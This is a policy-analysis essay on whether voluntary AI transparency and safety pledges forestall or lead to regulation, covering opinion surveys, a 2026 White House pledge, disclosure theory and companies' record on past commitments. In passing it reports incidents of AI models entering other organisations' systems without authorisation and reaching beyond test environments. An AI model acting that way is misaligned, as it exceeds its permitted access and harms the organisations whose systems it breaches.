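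People can picture a reduction in plastic packaging more easily than they can tell a thorough safety framework from a thin one. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56 per cent of the 1,690 American adults in Verasight's June survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. If people cannot tell how substantial a voluntary step is, shallow steps may reduce demand for regulation at least as much for AI as they did for packaging.

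Broad participation, however, is harder to achieve in AI because no consortium can bind newcomers or people who modify freely available models. If the public reacts to AI as it did to environmental problems, one company's safety framework will do little to reduce support for a law, and how many developers join a shared commitment will matter as much as what they promise.

### Surveys on AI laws and self-regulation

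Recent surveys measure demand for AI laws, but none of those described here tested whether telling respondents that companies had already acted changed their answers. The closest is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* and conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent chose nine times between two proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

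Average support for regulating AI was 5.28 on a seven-point scale. Respondents cared much more about what the rules were for than about who wrote them. A proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation, whereas one written by government was only about 3 points more likely to win than one written by technology firms. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between government and firms.

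Even the 3-point preference for government may overstate people's first reaction. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of choices a respondent saw than in the first, so it must have been slight at the start.

American pollsters who ask people to choose between government and companies find much larger differences. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 65 per cent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Respondents also preferred standards led by government to standards led by companies, by 62 per cent to 24. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50 per cent.

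These results are compatible with Lundgren and Tallberg's. The AI Policy Institute made respondents choose between government and companies, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg let them weigh that choice against other considerations and found that safety mattered more. People who care mainly about safety might accept a company scheme if they believed it made AI safe, which would fit the Swiss finding about credibility.

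The AI Policy Institute's figures also show how much support for a strict law depends on the alternative. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's won by 63 per cent to 17 against no regulation, but lost by 21 to 66 against mandatory safety standards. The moderate option drew people away from the strict one, much as voluntary action did in the environmental experiments. But the moderate option here was a binding law, so a voluntary offer might not have had the same effect.

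Large majorities support legally requiring what some AI companies already do. Verasight found that 89 per cent of adults would require companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, as several developers already do in their system cards. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of Massachusetts voters supported a bill that would require major developers to create safety frameworks. Anthropic, which has had such a framework since 2023, sponsored that poll.

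These figures fit one half of the hypothesis. The evidence for the other half is weaker, because 80 per cent of Verasight's respondents also wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system, which goes well beyond disclosure. Voluntary transparency has not removed the demand for stricter rules, but it may have reduced it, since nobody knows what the figure would have been if developers had published nothing.

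Distrust of AI companies may limit how far voluntary action lowers the demand for regulation. In a Verasight survey, 43 per cent of respondents thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Many Americans do not see company action and law as alternatives. Gallup and the think tank SCSP found majorities in favour of both government regulation and collaboration between companies on shared rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, though voters agreed little on who should regulate it.

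Trust in companies may affect support for AI laws mainly by changing how risky AI seems. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the link between trust in the company and support for stronger regulation disappeared after controlling for perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg, who also controlled for perceived risk, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. The effect of AI disclosure is therefore hard to predict, because much of what developers publish is about danger. A safety framework that explains how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could reassure readers about the developer but alarm them about the model. If the alarm is stronger, publishing the framework would increase support for a law.

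## The White House pledge of 2026 and the missing federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House. Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI. Because Trump already opposed such a law, it is hard to argue that the pledge forestalled one, which is the effect that critics of voluntary action would expect.

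The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In the second title, "Super Intelligence" means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, whereas researchers usually reserve the term for AI far more capable than any human. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

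### What the companies promised

The pledge is one page long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company is to set up four "layers of controls and audits". The table also gives the deadlines that a White House task force later agreed with the developers.

| Layer | What the company sets up | Who does the work | Deadline |
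|---|---|---|---|
| First | Monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use | The company's own staff | 31 January 2027 |
| Second | Checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems | An internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Third | An independent assessment of the same controls | An outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
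| Fourth | Oversight of the other three layers, based on reports from each | An independent committee of the board | 31 January 2027 |

The monitoring must cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this wording to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

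A company that keeps the pledge will show a good deal to its auditor and board, but none of the four layers requires it to publish anything or send anything to the government. The signers wrote that the layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The public would have to base that confidence on knowing that an audit took place, without seeing the result.

The companies also left the difficult technical choices for later. The pledge's four layers include no test a model must pass and no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards as models improve.

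### Who enforces the pledge

Nobody has the job of punishing a company that breaks the pledge. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Thierer's argument that existing law holds developers to their public promises depends largely on that agency. Even if the agency wanted to act, it would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a promise as general as "robust internal controls".

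A federal task force now has some oversight of the pledge. In early October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, which would include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December, the task force and the developers had agreed on the deadlines in the table, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The order is odd, since the people who check the controls are due a month before the controls themselves. LaCasse adds that it is unknown what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

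### Federal control without a statute

The administration had already chosen a voluntary scheme in June, when Trump signed an executive order that Khan (2026) identifies as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement.

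*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After that, any developer had good reason to get the government's agreement before releasing a model, even though no statute required it.

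The comparison with licensing is imperfect, because a licensing law normally sets out what an applicant must show and how to appeal a refusal. In November the technology news outlet The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Developers may therefore be handing over a great deal under the June order, partly under pressure, while the public learns almost nothing about it.

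Although Congress had passed no law, the federal government could already keep a model off the market. In 2026, companies faced a regulatory threat from the President at least as much as from legislators. Their pledge may have been an attempt to discourage him from using export controls again. If so, Egorov and Harstad's model, in which the regulator can act at once, fits better than Lyon and Maxwell's.

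### Whether the pledge forestalled a law

In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, broad participation in modest steps was enough to weaken support for strict laws. The pledge fits that description, since most of the leading American developers signed it and its terms did not oblige any of them to delay a model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pledge as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. It also came five weeks before congressional elections. An industry that expected those failures to lead to a law would have wanted to act at about that time.

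The administration also used the pledge to argue that companies could govern themselves. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The Vice President said the same day that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. These statements come close to claiming that voluntary transparency can substitute for regulation.

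Some signers were more cautious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the pledge "a start". The pledge acknowledges that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", a mild form of the claim that voluntary transparency is a step towards regulation.

The companies also had commercial reasons to sign. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic risks. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". A company worried about customers and investors might have signed the same pledge even if no law was expected, so the timing alone does not establish a political motive.

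There is better evidence that the pledge did not prevent a law. Trump opposed legislation before he signed the pledge, and Congress would have needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had doubts unrelated to the pledge. He told reporters that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Without the pledge, there would almost certainly still have been no federal law that autumn.

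The people who wanted a law did not give up either, whereas in Lyon and Maxwell's model they would have done so if the pledge had forestalled one. Within ten days of the signing, Senator Maria Cantwell had a framework for frontier AI under discussion. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) reviews it. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, none of which the pledge provides for.

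None of the three proposals has become law, and they differ in how much they would require of AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

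Khan notes that in June, before the pledge, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte had circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI, which later signed the pledge, also asked for a federal framework that month. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* included the voluntary commitments that developers had already made to the White House among its building blocks.

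In November Cantwell and a Republican senator, Mike Rounds, asked Clayton in a letter for strong security standards for autonomous AI agents and faster work on defences against cyberattacks. Cantwell had her own framework by then, so she seems to have wanted legislation as well as action from the administration.

The pledge did not stop anyone from proposing a law, but it could still help to block or weaken one. Democrats will lead the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that its members are keen to regulate but that any bill will have to survive a veto, which he sees as an opening for a light-touch law. The four layers would be a convenient text for such a compromise, because the companies have accepted them and the President has put his name to them. A law based on them would make the pledge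 a step towards regulation, but it might also draw votes away from the stronger bills.

The deadlines could affect that contest. If a company misses one without consequence, sponsors of the stronger bills can cite it as an example of why voluntary promises need penalties. If all the companies meet them, opponents can argue that a law would add little, though the public will struggle to judge how good the audits are.

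### The arguments over the pledge

The libertarian Cato Institute gave the pledge a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step that charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The pledge has the advantage of speed, since its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The outside audit should also make the pledge more credible to the public, if the Swiss findings carry over.

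Yet Londono also sees possible benefits in a federal statute, provided that it overrides state law, because he considers a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing. A voluntary pledge cannot override state law, so someone who likes the pledge may still want Congress to act, though for different reasons from the legislators who want power to block models. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so none offers what Londono wants.

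In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The pledge's text supports this objection. A developer could hire an evaluator to examine a narrow set of controls, receive a good report and truthfully announce that it had completed the third layer. None of the four layers would reveal how much the evaluator had been unable to examine.

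Other critics want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that the only way to reduce the risks was "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that a list of required controls omits, but it works less well for a disaster so large that the company could not pay.

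A New York Times report on the day of the signing gave some support to Pascal's point about the race. As Basu relates it, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the second layer can do little if executives in a hurry ignore it. The fourth layer sensibly addresses that problem by having the team also report to an independent committee of the board. This would work only if directors were willing to slow down their own company when its rivals had not.

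Courts may settle some liability questions before Congress does. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such cases could make the pledge's audits less candid. If a company fears that a frank report will help someone sue it, its lawyers may want the auditor to write less down, much as lawyers removed the compliance questions from the datasheets that Gebru and colleagues tested.

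### The Dumfries House Principles

A British initiative in December 2026 took a more general approach. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles. Under them, developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. The principles also cover fairness, human dignity and environmental protection.

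The British text is thus more explicit about transparency than the American one, but harder to hold anyone to. A company either has or has not engaged an outside evaluator by 31 December, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a model is transparent by design. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are.

The two documents also had different sponsors. Trump can veto a bill, so companies that please him gain some protection from Congress. The King does not make government policy, and the Ditchley Foundation has no power to regulate. Companies that signed the principles may have improved their reputations, but they got no promise from the British government to leave them unregulated. A few days earlier, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had warned that AI was nearing a "tipping point" and called for governments to cooperate on controlling it.

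## Why some companies disclose without a law and others do not

Companies may disclose information because their customers would think worse of them if they kept quiet. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions this pressure is enough to make almost every company disclose, a process economists call unravelling. Unravelling is the best theoretical support for the claim that voluntary transparency can substitute for regulation, because it works even if no company fears a law.

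### How silence unravels

Suppose AI developers fall into five equally large groups, which score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 on a safety test. Customers know this but not which developer got which score. They pay each developer in proportion to the score they expect it to have. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing.

Suppose equal numbers of developers score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and customers know this but not which developer has which score. If every developer is silent, customers expect the average, 60, so developers that scored 100 gain by publishing. Customers can then work out that the remaining developers average 50, so those with 80 publish too. The average of the silent developers falls to 40, and those with 60 publish. The rest average 30, so those with 40 publish. Customers now know that any developer still silent scored 20, and they would learn nothing new from a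 law requiring publication.

For this to work, disclosure must place little burden on the developer, and customers must be able to check what is disclosed. They must also know what a silent developer is withholding and draw the right conclusion from its silence. The table shows where the process stops when one of these conditions fails, if developers are generally silent at the start.

| What goes wrong | Who publishes | Score customers expect from a silent developer |
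|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Developers with 40 or more | 20 |
| Publishing costs as much as losing 15 points | Developers with 60 or more | 30 |
| Customers cannot check a published score | Nobody whom customers believe | 60 |
| Half the developers never ran the test | Tested developers with 60 or more | 51 |
| Half the customers assume that a silent developer is average | Developers with 60 or more | 45 on average, though the true figure is 30 |

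In the fourth row, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no result. The same can happen in Lyon and Maxwell's model of selective disclosure. In the last row, customers overestimate silent developers, which therefore earn more than they would if everyone reasoned correctly.

Each failure calls for a different law. A duty to publish would be enough to correct what the customers in the last row believe. The law would also have to require testing if some developers never ran the test, and provide for audits if customers cannot check the scores. Where disclosure is expensive, a law could force companies to disclose, but the information might be worth less than the cost of disclosing it.

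### Whether readers are suspicious of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, learns a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can show it to the other player, the receiver, or show nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one.

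The sender pays nothing to show the number, the receiver can trust it, and both players know that the sender has one. The game's design guarantees every condition except the last, so only the players' reasoning can stop the unravelling. If they reason as the theory assumes, senders show every number from 2 upwards and receivers take silence to mean 1.

In practice, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. They understood the game and had noticed that they would benefit from withholding.

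Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. AI customers seldom get such feedback either. A lender that buys a scoring model without published error rates may never learn what they were. Omissions are also harder to notice in a long system card than in the game, where receivers could see that one number was missing, because the reader has to think of the test that was left out. A large corporate buyer, however, can ask for the result and refuse to sign a contract without it, which the receivers in the game could not do.

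### What AI developers leave out

If readers don't notice when companies leave information out, a public list of what each company has withheld might help. The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides such a list for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition, which covers the developers' main models as of May 2025.

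The Index awards one point for each of 100 items that a developer discloses. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The items include the five largest sources of licensed training data and the energy used to train the model. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. They then sent every company its draft scores, and the companies' replies raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

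A high score means that a company is open, not that its models are safe. Companies can also earn some points by saying they lack the information and naming the supplier that has it.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The thirteen companies averaged 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the fall since 2024 is due to changes in the questions, as the researchers made several stricter, added 55 and kept only 9 unchanged.

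There is firmer evidence that companies did less to be transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that fourteen companies prepared reports for the Index in 2024 and only seven in 2025, although the researchers asked more companies the second time. Participation fell from 74 to 30 per cent of those asked. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped preparing reports, so the researchers compiled theirs from public sources. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training in 2024 but not in 2025.

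Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and received no score. Refusing was safer for them than answering badly, the opposite of what unravelling requires. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another said that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses.

Yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM reports that the four such companies in the Index earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. This fits the theory, since business customers can ask questions before they buy. But all four prepared their own reports, which tends to raise a score, and two release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Thirteen companies are too few to show which of these factors explains the difference.

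The largest developers seem to have less to gain from openness. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* goes further and concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives. The pattern among business sellers gives some reason to doubt that, because customers also give companies an incentive to disclose.

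Companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Six of the thirteen, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Unravelling is unlikely to bring out the sources of training data, because naming them could invite lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The writers and artists who most want to know the sources are also mostly not customers, so a developer would lose little revenue from them by staying silent.

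Developers disclose more about test results, which customers use to choose a model. Outsiders often cannot check these results, because many companies give too little detail to repeat their tests. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these subjects. They report that the first edition of the Index influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. If they are right about that influence, a voluntary exercise contributed to lawmaking even though it did not produce lasting openness. That would be consistent with the claim that voluntary transparency is a step towards regulation.

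### Why teams document their systems

A company can disclose only what someone has recorded. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. Up to 2022, the studies often found that teams kept no records relevant to matters such as fairness, or kept them piecemeal. Where such records existed, someone had usually made them on their own initiative.

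More recent studies describe documentation as a regular task, often with designated staff. Teams use model cards and datasheets more than they used to, and some keep internal databases of user-reported failures. In some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets, which has helped sustain the work even though it takes a lot of time.

The main obstacle, mentioned in more than 120 of the 161 studies, is that employers give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The people who do this work often depend on schedules and budgets set by product teams, and managers resist the work when it would delay a launch. Documentation is also difficult because models change faster than staff can update the records, teams follow different standards, and responsibility for the records is often unclear. Start-ups find all this harder than large technology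 companies do, because they are short of money and under pressure to release a product.

Employees who want more support from their managers for transparency work propose tools that would reduce the effort, or point to the company's reputation and long-term profits. Evidence that customers want the information can also help. In two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers' demand for it became visible. Unravelling relies on this pressure from customers, which seems to work best when they ask directly.

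The prospect of regulation also lets these employees present documentation as preparation for doing business in a regulated market, an argument managers take more seriously than an appeal to ethics. Deng and colleagues found that companies often write internal policies, create specialist posts and set aside money before any rule is enforced. The argument is most persuasive in companies that already have legal and compliance departments.

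A company trying to forestall a law will probably produce different documents from one preparing to comply with it. The first needs reassuring publications, while the second needs accurate internal records, which it may never publish. The prospect of a law could therefore improve what a company knows about its systems without improving what the public knows. If so, when a bill stalls, employees who had been citing it would lose one of their better arguments for keeping accurate records.

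Regulation can also encourage paperwork that changes little. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and compare it to how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Many set up formal procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct, even where their practices stayed the same. The review describes something similar in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Organisations there made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or the expert staff to do it.

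This research relies heavily on what people say about their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These developers may face the same pressures, but one that releases models every few months could find it even harder to keep its records up to date.

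### Asking every company the same questions

Voluntary reports are hard to compare when each company decides what to write about. Hersey (2025) reports in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* that speakers at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 complained about this. Companies had begun to publish the safety documents they had promised in Seoul the year before. Sara Hooker of the developer Cohere said her company's document focused on privacy, security and the effects of working in many languages, while others were more concerned with long-term risks. A reader comparing the two kinds would learn what each company worried about, but not which managed a given risk better.

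The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework that month to deal with the problem. It is based on the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries drew up in 2023 through their Hiroshima process. Every participant answers the same questions, on subjects including testing, incident handling and ways of identifying AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Participants must report at least once every 12 months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

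A common list of questions helps with one of the conditions for unravelling, because readers can see when a participant has avoided a question. It does less for the other conditions, because participants vouch for the accuracy of their own answers and can answer vaguely. Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface said companies had used vague phrases such as "we may decide" in their Seoul documents, and she wanted legislation to back up the commitments. Peter Sarlin, who co-founded the AI company Silo AI, saw voluntary commitments as a possible bridge to legislation but complained that they gave developers yet another layer of work.

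*From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* compares the framework to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks, which let governments add up and compare the results. This comparison counts against relying on voluntary disclosure, because regulators require many of the banks' disclosures.

Only 20 organisations reported in 2025. Nearly every company that builds or uses AI has so far stayed out, so readers have little reason to think worse of any one company for doing so.

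In May 2026 the OECD (2026) released a simpler version of its reporting framework to attract smaller firms and companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. By then more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026. It should give some indication of how many of those companies followed through.

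## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The promises that leading AI developers made to the White House in 2023 and to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 are older, and give a better idea of whether companies follow through. By the end of 2024, there was public evidence that the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had done about half of what they promised.

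### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies offered the commitments as a precursor to regulation rather than a substitute for it, saying they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

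*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the evidence they had published. The table shows which commitments involve transparency, and to whom, with the average score for each.

| Commitment | Transparency to | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave (red-teaming) | Nobody | 35% |
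| Share information about risks | Other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | Nobody | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Nobody | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | People who hear or see them | 92% |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | The public | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | Nobody | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and help citizens understand it | The public, in part | 35% |

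The July version of the pledge applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The September version applied only to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledge, and the newcomers included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The companies promised to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable and be open with outsiders. Their most concrete promise was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company would decide when this exception applied, but it was still supposed to share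 more with trusted bodies such as its own government.

### The record up to the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of 16 companies, using only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024.

The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13.

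The companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, partly because eight of them made no models that produce audio or images and received full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment. Without the automatic points, the companies' overall score falls from 53 to 50 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because Palantir gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. A low score here is weak evidence of poor security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief.

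On public reporting, the commitment that matters most for transparency, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. This is roughly what the theory of unravelling predicts. Customers choose a model for its abilities, so a company that doesn't disclose them loses sales, but it may lose little by withholding safety tests.

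The main limit of these scores is that they measure what companies published, not what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their compliance. A company that scored zero for red-teaming may have tested its models thoroughly without disclosing it. Other scores are probably too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

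Some evidence suggests that the low scores reflect a lack of action as well as a lack of disclosure. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on testing and watermarks than on information sharing, public reporting and flaw reporting by outsiders. However, the companies gave short replies and had reason to present themselves well.

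Vague wording made the commitments harder to score. A commitment to "protect children", for example, could refer to what a model generates, who uses it or what else the company sells. The two researchers initially agreed on only 76 per cent of the 480 scores.

### Missing reports and rewritten promises

Since 2024, the clearest lapses in public reporting have involved particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. But the public could already use the model, and a model card is most useful to people when they are deciding whether to use it.

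OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The 2023 pledge applied to models more capable than the "current" frontier, and nobody has the authority to decide whether that means the frontier in July 2023 or the frontier when a model is released. The pledge covered GPT-4.1 under the first reading, because it was more capable than GPT-4, but not under the second.

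Companies have also changed the promises themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change. Anthropic also cited its rivals' conduct when it dropped its promise to pause development.

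This argument is reasonable, since a careful company that falls behind may have little influence over how the technology develops. But promises with this condition are weakest when a competitor is behaving recklessly, which is when the public would most want the other companies to keep them. Revisions also make compliance difficult to score, because a company that drops a promise it was about to break will appear fully compliant under the new text unless someone has kept the old one. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers deep, where they are hard to find.

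### When a company marks its own work

A company that writes a promise, runs the tests and reports the result can fall short at any of these stages without saying anything false. Meta said it had kept the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce counted paying people who report security flaws towards its commitments, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems. Both companies could defend their readings because the White House never stated what evidence would be enough to show that a commitment had been kept.

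Anthropic does better than most AI companies at showing its reasoning. Its website lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a model for other companies. But its August 2026 risk report shows how much still depends on the company's wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

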